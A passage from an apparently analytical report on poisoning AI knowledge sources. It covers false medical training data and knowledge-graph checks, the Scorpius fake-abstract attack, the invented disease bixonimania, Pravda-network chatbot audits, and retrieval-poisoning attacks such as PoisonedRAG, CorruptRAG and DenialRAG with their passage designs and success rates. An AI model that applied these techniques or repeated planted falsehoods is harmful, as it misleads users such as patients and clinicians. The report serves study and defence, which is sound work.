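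A benchmark score may also drop for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter open model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on the general test MMLU fell by 4.39 points. A second copy, trained on true statements in the same format, lost almost as much. The 0.31-point difference between the two was within the range of chance, so the drop came mainly from the extra training.

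Even a test for the planted claim can miss it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When the researchers asked the models for accounts of the fires, 15 of 36 mentioned arson arrests, compared with one of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other eight. A medical model's answers might similarly omit the invented percentage from a fake trial and still advise against the drug.

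Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend tests that require a model to work through realistic cases, such as OpenAI's HealthBench and Stanford's MedHELM. They expect these tests to reveal faulty reasoning even when a model answers exam questions correctly. Free-form answers give a planted falsehood more room to appear, but the paper reports no experiment on a poisoned model, and a realistic case about diabetes still won't expose a falsehood about vaccines. Goh and colleagues also want developers to document where their training data came from and hospitals to verify this before they use a model. This addresses the problem earlier, when false text enters the training data.

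### Checking the answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues first tried three ordinary remedies on poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. They told a model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with the closest match from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. The researchers warn that models trained to follow instructions and use retrieved text might respond better, so the failures are weak evidence about modern assistants.

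The remedy they propose checks the model's output without changing the model. It relies on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations between concepts such as drugs, diseases and genes. Each entry is a triple of two concepts and the relation between them. The team used a graph called BIOS, which had 416,302 triples connecting 21,706 concepts after they removed synonyms.

Take the false claim that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke, the kind that involves bleeding in the brain. GPT-4 first reads the passage and extracts the claim as a triple:

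(aspirin, treats, haemorrhagic stroke)

Next, an embedding model trained on PubMed searches finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. Here it matches "treats" to the graph's term, "may treat". It can also match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma", though the software uses an exact match when there is one. The software then looks up the complete triple. BIOS contains no entry in which aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke, so the software flags the claim as possible misinformation.

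Denials need an extra step because the graph records very few negative facts. To check the true statement that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, the software again looks for the positive version and fails to find it. It then detects the "not" and reverses the result, so the statement passes. But the system therefore accepts any denial whose positive version is missing from the graph. If BIOS did not yet record that a new vaccine prevents a disease, the false claim that it does not would also pass.

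### What 91.9 per cent recall means

The abstract of the paper gives the check a recall of 91.9 per cent and an F1 of 85.7 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful passages that the system flags. Precision, which was 80.3 per cent, is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857

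These numbers depend heavily on how many of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1 per cent, the share of all passages that the system classified correctly, and the proportion of harmful passages follows from the three figures together. For a test of 1,000 passages, the size given in Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), they imply roughly these counts:

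| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless | 161 | 124 |

About 715 of the 1,000 passages were harmful. A system that flagged every passage would have had 100 per cent recall and an F1 of 83.4 per cent, only 2.3 points below the knowledge-graph check. The check also wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless passages.

Harmful passages should be much rarer in normal use. If they made up 7 per cent of a model's output and the check kept the same error rates, it would catch 64 of the 70 harmful passages in every 1,000 but also flag about 525 harmless ones. Doctors would probably stop reading the warnings. The method could still be useful for choosing passages for a second, more careful check, and it shows exactly which claim failed.

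Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since the system treats a missing fact as a false one. The problem got worse when the researchers replaced BIOS with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Institutes of Health maintains. UMLS contained only about 11 per cent of the true relations in their test and had no path linking appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Recall rose to 94.5 per cent because the system flagged nearly everything, while precision fell to 72.1 per cent.

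### One abstract among 3.8 million

BIOS covers more because software compiled it from PubMed papers. The check therefore assumes that the medical literature is sound, and a false published paper could enter the graph as fact. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this type of graph can be corrupted.

The graph drew on 3,818,528 papers and linked 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Researchers use such graphs to look for new treatments. Software turns each drug and disease into an embedding based on its links, then ranks the drugs by how relevant they appear to a given disease. An attacker who wants to promote a drug must raise its rank.

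The researchers first added a single false link directly to the graph, between the promoted drug and the target disease. The share of drugs in the top ten for their target disease rose from 1.9 to 64.3 per cent, and 48.2 per cent came first. Attackers can't usually edit the graph, so the researchers then built Scorpius, a system that alters it by adding fake abstracts to the literature. Scorpius selects a link that would raise the drug's rank without looking too suspicious, has ChatGPT write an abstract that implies the link, and has a second, biomedical language model rewrite the abstract. The link may connect the drug and disease through a third concept rather than directly. With one such abstract added to the 3.8 million real ones, 71.3 per cent of drug–disease pairs moved from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The researchers worked on their own copy of the data and published no fake papers.

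One fake abstract can have so much influence because most other papers don't discuss the two concepts it links. When papers disagree about how two concepts are related, the graph uses the majority view, but if no earlier paper connects them, the fake abstract alone determines the result. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, probably because they have fewer genuine links to outweigh a false one. Promoting a drug for every disease at once was much harder.

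Yang, Xu and colleagues also built a filter to remove suspicious links. Its strictest setting weakened the attack but removed many real links and made the rankings less useful. A detector based on GPT-4 did worse. Even a strict version let through 78.2 per cent of the fake abstracts, and human reviewers could not easily tell the fakes from real ones.

This experiment attacked a ranking, whereas Alber and colleagues' check looks up individual facts. The indirect links that Scorpius often selects would not make a false claim pass that check, but a direct link would. An attacker could therefore, in principle, plant a falsehood in the training corpus and a matching abstract in the literature, so that the check confirms the model's error.

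### Curated graphs and weighted sources

One response is to use a graph that experts maintain and infer more from its limited contents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this with UMLS in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. Their system, FAITH, finds the shortest chain of relations between the two concepts in a claim, so the graph doesn't need a direct entry for that claim. It scores how closely the relations in the chain resemble the claimed one, and gives lower scores to chains that pass through very general concepts. FAITH's scores matched clinicians' judgements considerably better than existing automatic measures did.

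When FAITH cannot find a concept in UMLS, it marks the claim as "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This avoids treating every gap as a falsehood, but a lie about a drug too new for the graph would not lower the score. This matters because new drugs were among the easiest to promote in the Scorpius experiments. Another limitation is that Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH on the mistakes of ordinary models, whereas a poisoner could choose claims that exploit its weaknesses.

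Another reply keeps the machine-built graph but gives more weight to relations that several papers support. *MedKGent*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a graph that language models built from 10 million PubMed abstracts. The extracting model reads each abstract several times, and the share of readings in which a relation appears becomes its confidence score. Further papers raise the score. In the researchers' example, a relation at 0.7 gains support from a second paper at 0.9 and rises to 0.97, which is what the standard rule for combining independent evidence gives:

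1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.9) = 0.97

The first score measures how consistently the model extracts a relation, which doesn't show whether the paper is honest. A clearly written fake should score well, and a second fake would reinforce the first. To hinder an attacker, the weighting would have to depend on who wrote the papers and where they appeared, for example by requiring support from two unconnected research groups. The Scorpius results offer some support for this, since a graph built from peer-reviewed articles was harder to poison than one of the same size built from preprints, which researchers post before peer review. However, requiring two groups would mean that a real discovery had to wait for a second group to confirm it.

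Preferring newer findings would solve that problem but create another. *KEPo* (2026) presents an attack on systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, in which forged text makes a falsehood look like the latest development in real knowledge. On a medical graph, the attack produced the answer the attacker wanted in 42 to 45 per cent of trials when the system searched the whole graph, and in 57 to 60 per cent when it searched only around the relevant concepts.

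Recording the sources of every relation is useful whichever weighting a graph's owner chooses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues store the PubMed number of each supporting paper, so if a journal retracts a fake, the owner can find the relations that depend on it and remove them. There is no comparable record for a language model that has already trained on the same paper.

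## False documents published on the open web: an invented disease and the Pravda network

Unlike the researchers who trained the poisoned medical models, someone outside an AI company can usually only publish a false document on the open web and wait for AI systems to pick it up. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tried this in 2024 with a disease she and her team had made up.

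### An invented eyelid disease

Osmanovic Thunström noticed that few of her medicine and psychology students knew where a language model's information comes from. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted a case she could trace from a loose mention of a condition to "a full-blown disease" in the models. The team invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. The name alone should make a doctor suspicious, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

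The team began in mid-March 2024 with the first of two posts on Medium, a blogging site open to anyone. Two preprints followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), posted on 26 April, describes software that recognises the disease in photographs with 92 per cent accuracy. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024), posted on 6 May, describes a four-week trial in which blue lamps darkened people's eyelids.

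Both preprints are full of signs that they are fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the university does not exist. The listed funder is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the first preprint thanks a colleague for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. Its results section contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". A specialist would also notice that the "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and that some participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

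The abstracts, however, contain none of the plain admissions. A system that retrieves passages could easily pick up an abstract or a paragraph about symptoms without the sentence saying that the paper is made up. Nobody has reported which passages the chatbots used.

By April 2024, chatbots were describing the invented disease as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis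 and allergies. It brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Doctors also described bixonimania as real. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. The article reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention made the disease more credible to chatbots, but gives no before-and-after measurements. The journal's editor-in-chief withdrew the article in a *Retraction* of 30 March 2026 because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision.

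In 2025, ChatGPT could still suggest the invented disease to someone with sore eyes and pink eyelids. *Nature* published its report on 7 April 2026, and several chatbots gave corrected answers afterwards. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content", almost two years after posting it.

### Training or live search

A chatbot can repeat a false web page because the page was in its training corpus, or because it found the page by searching the web while answering. Any planted text in the earliest answers, from April 2024, almost certainly came from live search, although Osmanovic Thunström explained her experiment mainly in terms of training, in particular on the web archive Common Crawl. At the end of that month, the oldest blog post was at most about six weeks old and the first preprint had been online for only a few days. Developers usually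 need months to collect a corpus, train a model and release it. By 2025, either route was possible.

Dates can rule out training as the source of a false claim, but showing that it was the source takes other evidence. The simplest test is to ask the same model the same question with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search. An investigator can also take the page offline, which should soon affect an answer based on search but not one the model learned in training.

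Citations are of limited help, because an answer without a link may still rest on a page that the model has just read. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation that assesses news sites, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The model searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced citations.

The most direct evidence that a model was trained on an article comes from text completion, in which researchers give the model the article's opening and see whether it continues with the original wording. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, used this method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had no assistant training. Given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed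 American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. This could hardly have happened by chance, so the article or a copy of it was very probably in the training data. Failure to reproduce an article is weaker evidence that the model did not train on it, because a model can learn a claim without memorising its wording.

The remedy depends on whether the false content comes from live search or from the model itself. An operator can block a site from live search straight away, but DFRLab argues that only a full and expensive retraining removes false content from a model. That claim is probably too strong, since later training weakened planted behaviour in several of the backdoor experiments, though the developer has to know what to correct.

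### What the bixonimania experiment can establish

The experiment had no control. The team could have invented a second disease, published nothing about it, and asked the chatbots the same questions. Language models sometimes go along with a false premise, so Copilot might have called any plausible-sounding name an intriguing and rare condition. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the team's text had reached a chatbot, provided the question had not mentioned it. The strongest evidence comes from conversations in which a user described symptoms and the chatbot supplied the disease's name. The team had coined that name, so a chatbot was very unlikely to produce it unless the text had reached it in some form.

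The experiment with the invented disease proves that a few crude fakes can end up in medical answers. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the published accounts do not say how many questions the team asked or how many answers left the disease out. It also doesn't separate the influence of the blog posts from that of the preprints or, later, the *Cureus* article. Alber and colleagues could make such comparisons because they trained clean models alongside the poisoned ones.

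The result is also weak evidence about falsehoods on well-covered subjects. Every page about bixonimania was the team's own work or relied on it, so a search for the name could find nothing to contradict them. Researchers who study search engines call a question with few or no reliable sources a data void. A false page can dominate the results in a data void simply because it has little competition. Data voids are also central to a dispute about Russian propaganda.

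### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 40 publish in Russian under domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Others cover themes or people, and the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media lists sites named after NATO, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. The network copies and translates material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing original articles, and it published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

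Few people read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

The evidence for this intention is circumstantial. The network publishes a lot for a small audience, and in January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". DFRLab also points out that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, though ordinary publishers do the same to attract search engines. The network could mislead AI systems whether or not anyone intends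 it to, and several groups have tried to measure how often this happens.

### NewsGuard's audit and the reply from Harvard's journal

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its March 2025 report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false stories that Pravda sites spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It presented each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots debunked the story in 48 per cent of the 450 responses and gave no clear answer in 18 per cent. Seven of the ten cited Pravda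 articles directly.

Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. Their audit cannot support this, because it tested 15 stories, and 3.6 million is the number of articles the network published, not the number any system took in.

A month later, on 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues ran their own test for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) referred to a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a falsehood.

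Their explanation was data voids. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific claims found only on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad falsehoods that major news organisations had already debunked. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the rates of reference to Pravda were

NewsGuard's prompts: 14 / 160 ≈ 9 per cent
specific Pravda claims: 20 / 160 ≈ 13 per cent
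widely debunked claims: 0 / 96 = 0 per cent

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced references to Pravda on all kinds of subjects, but they appeared only where better sources were missing. The pattern is real, but it does not rule out grooming, because someone who fills the web with copied articles would expect to succeed mainly where nobody else has written anything. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but reply that Pravda translates everything in bulk without concentrating on obscure subjects. That is a fair point about the network's strategy, but the chatbot gives the same wrong answer whether or not Pravda meant to fill the void.

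### Why the two figures differ

NewsGuard's choice of questions explains part of the gap. Its 33 per cent figure combines all three ways of asking, including requests to help spread a falsehood, which few ordinary users make. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that wording can make a large difference. According to its own summary, chatbots used Kremlin-attributed sources for almost a quarter of queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views, but for just over 10 per cent of neutral ones.

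But easier subjects cannot fully explain the low rate in the Harvard journal's study, because ten of its 13 prompts were also obscure and five came from NewsGuard. The researchers tested four chatbots instead of ten, about six weeks after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the network. Developers had time to block the sites, and news coverage of the report may itself have filled some of the voids.

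The two teams also counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, but it did not publish its full prompts and coding rules, so outsiders cannot check the borderline cases. The 5 per cent figure, by contrast, may understate the problem, because it covers only answers that confirmed a claim. It excludes about ten others that presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", and a reader of such an answer might well conclude that an invented event was in dispute.

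Both samples are smaller than they look, because repeating a prompt shows how much a chatbot's answers vary but adds no new subjects. If every chatbot had got one more of the 13 prompts wrong each time, the rate would have risen by 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the 5 per cent rate itself.

Differences between the chatbots also complicate the data-void explanation. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported a falsehood, while nearly all the references to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini's errors might have come from its training, from pages it read without citing, or from guesswork. Guesswork is plausible because its answers to the same prompt differed in 17 per cent of comparisons, against 3 to 4 per cent for the other chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues consider guesswork unlikely as a general explanation because several chatbots supported the same false claims,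 but they did not test it.

### Larger audits in 2026

Three audits from 2026 widen the comparison. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large questions about data voids. In the largest audit, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Their *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) gives the main figures.

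| Audit | Source of the questions | Answers | Share supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda sites | 450 | 33 per cent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them obscure | 416 | 5 per cent |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | about 17 per cent |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in known data voids | 256 | 20 per cent (Claude), 34 per cent (Mistral) |
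| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | nearly 90,000 | under 10 per cent |

The measure in the last column varies between rows. GDI's headline figure, that both models repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of answers, includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 per cent. Multiplying the two shares gives the figures in the table, for example 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34 for Mistral.

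One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not, and only Russian state-aligned sites said it had. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers varied over eight attempts. In one it found no evidence that Russia had taken the village, and in another it stated the capture as fact. Someone who asked only once could not have known that the next answer might be the opposite.

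Greene and Shapiro found that support for Kremlin narratives fell further when the questions came from ordinary news. They criticise earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining clearly how they were chosen. Their own audit is the best available guide to what a typical user sees, but it is less informative about the worst cases, because an average over thousands of questions can hide a small group on which the models usually fail. GDI deliberately looked for that group. The results are compatible, because chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin claims in general but do so fairly often when reliable sources are missing. An analyst checking a report from an obscure village will encounter such data voids far more often than the average user.

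### Has Pravda entered the training data?

These audits tested chatbots' answers, and most of the chatbots could search the web, so the results are only weak evidence of what the models learned in training. DFRLab looked for Pravda in Common Crawl instead. The archive held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 but roughly 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. They could still affect a model's answers on subjects that few other sites cover.

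DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The evidence supports this for one older article from RT, a state outlet, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. There is no such evidence yet for the Pravda network. The Llama model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned their content.

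A model may not reproduce a site's content even when the archive holds its pages. Common Crawl held almost 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of an older Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of their content. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, were empty in the archive because they load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run. Press releases on the same network did not depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one of them almost word for word. Pravda's articles may also reach a corpus indirectly. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources. A filter that blocks Pravda's own domains would not remove a Wikipedia article that repeats its claims.

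Blocking domains has a similar limit in live search. GDI compared 34 pairs of Claude's answers, with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, 30 answers drew on search results that included those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not fall. It was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful.

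## Poisoned passages in a searchable document store: PoisonedRAG and its successors

A company assistant that searches an internal document store works much like a chatbot that searches the web, since both answer from a few passages that a search has just found. Document stores are easier to experiment on because a researcher can copy one and ask the same questions before and after adding false passages. Researchers can't remove the Pravda network from the web to see how chatbots would answer without it.

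In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment that poisoned a document store to make AI systems give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. They added five poisoned passages per question to stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the systems gave the attacker's answer at least about 90 per cent of the time.

### The store, the question and the target answer

Let D be the document store, Q a question, and k the number of passages the system reads before it answers. The retriever, which searches the store, turns Q and every passage in D into embeddings and scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's. Zou and colleagues mostly used the dot product of the two embeddings, q · p, which is the numerator of the cosine formula given earlier, and got similar results with the cosine. The language model then receives the question and the k highest-scoring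 passages, written Topₖ(Q, D).

The attacker picks M target questions and a wrong target answer R for each, then adds N poisoned passages per question. If Γ stands for all the added passages, the attacker wants to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, Topₖ(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. The attacker can write to the store but can't read it, and can't query or inspect the model. Zou and colleagues tested attackers who could inspect the retriever and attackers who could not.

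### Two conditions, two parts

An attacker with so little access can't maximise this expression directly, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions for each passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when this passage is the only text supplied. In a real attack the model will usually receive other passages too, but a passage that produces the target answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside others, and the attacker can test the generation condition in advance with any language model.

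The two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would rank very high but contains no answer, while a convincing false statement may not resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it. The passage P therefore has two parts, one after the other:

P = S ⊕ I

S gets the passage retrieved, and I carries the false information. A language model writes I in about 30 words and rewrites it if it fails to produce the target answer in a test. GPT-4 needed 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the question set.

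The retriever affects only how the attacker writes S. An attacker who can't inspect the retriever uses the target question as S, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. An attacker who can inspect it, perhaps because the system uses a public one, starts from the question and swaps words until the passage's embedding is as close as possible to the question's. Swapping words took about 26 seconds per passage and tended to turn S into a jumble that a human reader would notice.

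### Five passages among 2.7 million

An invented example shows why so little text is enough. A user asks a store of 2,681,468 passages, the size of the smallest one in the experiment, in what year the lighthouse at Wexcombe opened. The right answer is 1874. An attacker who wants the answer to be 1892 adds five passages. With k = 5, the ranking might change like this:

| Rank | Before the attack | Score | After the attack | Score |
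|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local history, gives 1874 | 0.81 | Poisoned passage, gives 1892 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Tourist guide, gives 1874 | 0.77 | Poisoned passage, gives 1892 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Life of the architect, no date | 0.70 | Poisoned passage, gives 1892 | 0.91 |
| 4 | Article on the harbour, no date | 0.68 | Poisoned passage, gives 1892 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Article on another lighthouse | 0.64 | Poisoned passage, gives 1892 | 0.88 |
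| 6 | Article on the coastguard | 0.63 | Local history, gives 1874 | 0.81 |

The poisoned passages make up about 0.0002 per cent of the store, but they are all that the model reads. Training on a corpus exposes a model to every accurate page about vaccines as well as the false ones, but a model that draws on a document store reads an accurate page only if it ranks in the top k results.

People who ask about other subjects would probably not notice the attack. Zou and colleagues put 1,000 unrelated questions to a poisoned store. Poisoned passages appeared in the results for 0.3 per cent of the questions and changed none of the answers. With the word-swapping version, they appeared for 0.9 per cent of the questions and changed 0.4 per cent of the answers.

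### Success rates

The experiment used three public question sets, each with its own document store. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several articles. Both stores contain Wikipedia text. MS-MARCO pairs Bing searches with web pages. The team drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for an attacker who could not inspect the retriever.

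| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97 | 99 | 91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 | 98 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 92 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95 | 98 | 91 |
| Vicuna-7B | 88 | 94 | 89 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| Vicuna-33B | 91 | 96 | 89 |

Giving the attacker access to the retriever helped little. Averaged over the eight models, it raised the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 94.0 to 96.5 per cent, made almost no difference on HotpotQA, and lowered the rate on MS-MARCO from about 91 to 89 per cent. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swapped words slightly garble the passage and that a plain question at the start helps persuade the model.

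Whether the passage needs both parts depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, passages containing only S always reached the top five search results but produced the target answer only 3 per cent of the time. Passages containing only I succeeded 69 per cent of the time, because the search found only about half of them. On HotpotQA, passages containing only I succeeded every time, so S was unnecessary.

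The rates in the table somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Software counted any reply containing the target answer as a success. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 replied that John Williams did in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber did in reality, and this counted as a success. When the researchers read the replies themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 per cent. With PaLM 2, the system also got only 70 per cent of those questions right before the attack, so for the rest the attacker had no right answer to overturn.

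More elaborate systems resisted only slightly better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved text before relying on it, still gave the target answer in 70 to 87 per cent of cases. Their checks mainly screen out irrelevant text, but poisoned passages are highly relevant. An agent that could run several searches before answering gave the target answer 72 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 58 per cent on HotpotQA and 52 per cent on MS-MARCO.

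### Reading more passages

The model reads k passages, and nearly all of them can be false if k is no larger than the number of poisoned passages. Beyond that point, the extra passages are genuine and the attack's success rate falls slowly. On HotpotQA with k = 50, the attack still worked 41 per cent of the time, although only a tenth of the passages were poisoned. Adding more poisoned passages raised the rate again. Reading 50 passages also makes every answer more expensive, including the great majority that are not under attack.

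Zou and colleagues also kept k at five and varied how many of the five passages were poisoned. On Natural Questions, success rose with the number of poisoned passages as follows:

1 of 5: 48 per cent
2 of 5: 76 per cent
3 of 5: 84 per cent
4 of 5: 90 per cent
5 of 5: 100 per cent

A single false passage among four genuine ones was therefore enough about half the time, even though nobody had designed it to work alone.

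### One passage that explains away the truth

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider planting five false passages per question unrealistic, because they take more effort to plant and are easier to notice. They examined the top five results for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most questions, fewer than three were truly relevant, so five false passages would outnumber the relevant ones. This also means a single false passage often competes with few relevant ones, like a false web page in a data void.

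The CorruptRAG attack adds one passage per question and requires the attacker to know the right answer. The passage repeats the question, then states that the right answer is outdated and that the target answer is the latest information. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as a more natural statement, which is meant to affect related questions as well.

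On four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 83 per cent for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one passage. When the researchers added five correct texts per question and raised k to ten, PoisonedRAG fell to between 1 and 17 per cent, but CorruptRAG stayed between 72 and 81. Adding correct texts does little to counter CorruptRAG because its passage already describes them all as outdated. A detector that looked for instructions missed at least 90 per cent of the CorruptRAG passages because, like the false memo in Harrow's files, they contain only statements.

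*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an attack that openly disputes the right answer. Other single-passage attacks had mostly avoided mentioning the right answer, presumably because doing so might prompt the model to give it. A DenialRAG passage has at most 100 words. It states the target answer, includes the key terms of the question, names the right answer and dismisses it as an old mistake, and ends with an official-sounding source. Naming the right answer made the attack more effective. Across four models, the full passage succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66.5 per cent when the denial did not name the right answer and 58.2 per cent when there was no denial.

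### No attack is strongest on every model

Zhurekbay and colleagues then compared five single-passage attacks on eight models: DenialRAG, one-passage PoisonedRAG, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, a direct injected instruction, and AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented expert or institutional citations. They used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table averages the attacks' success rates, in per cent, over the three sets of questions.

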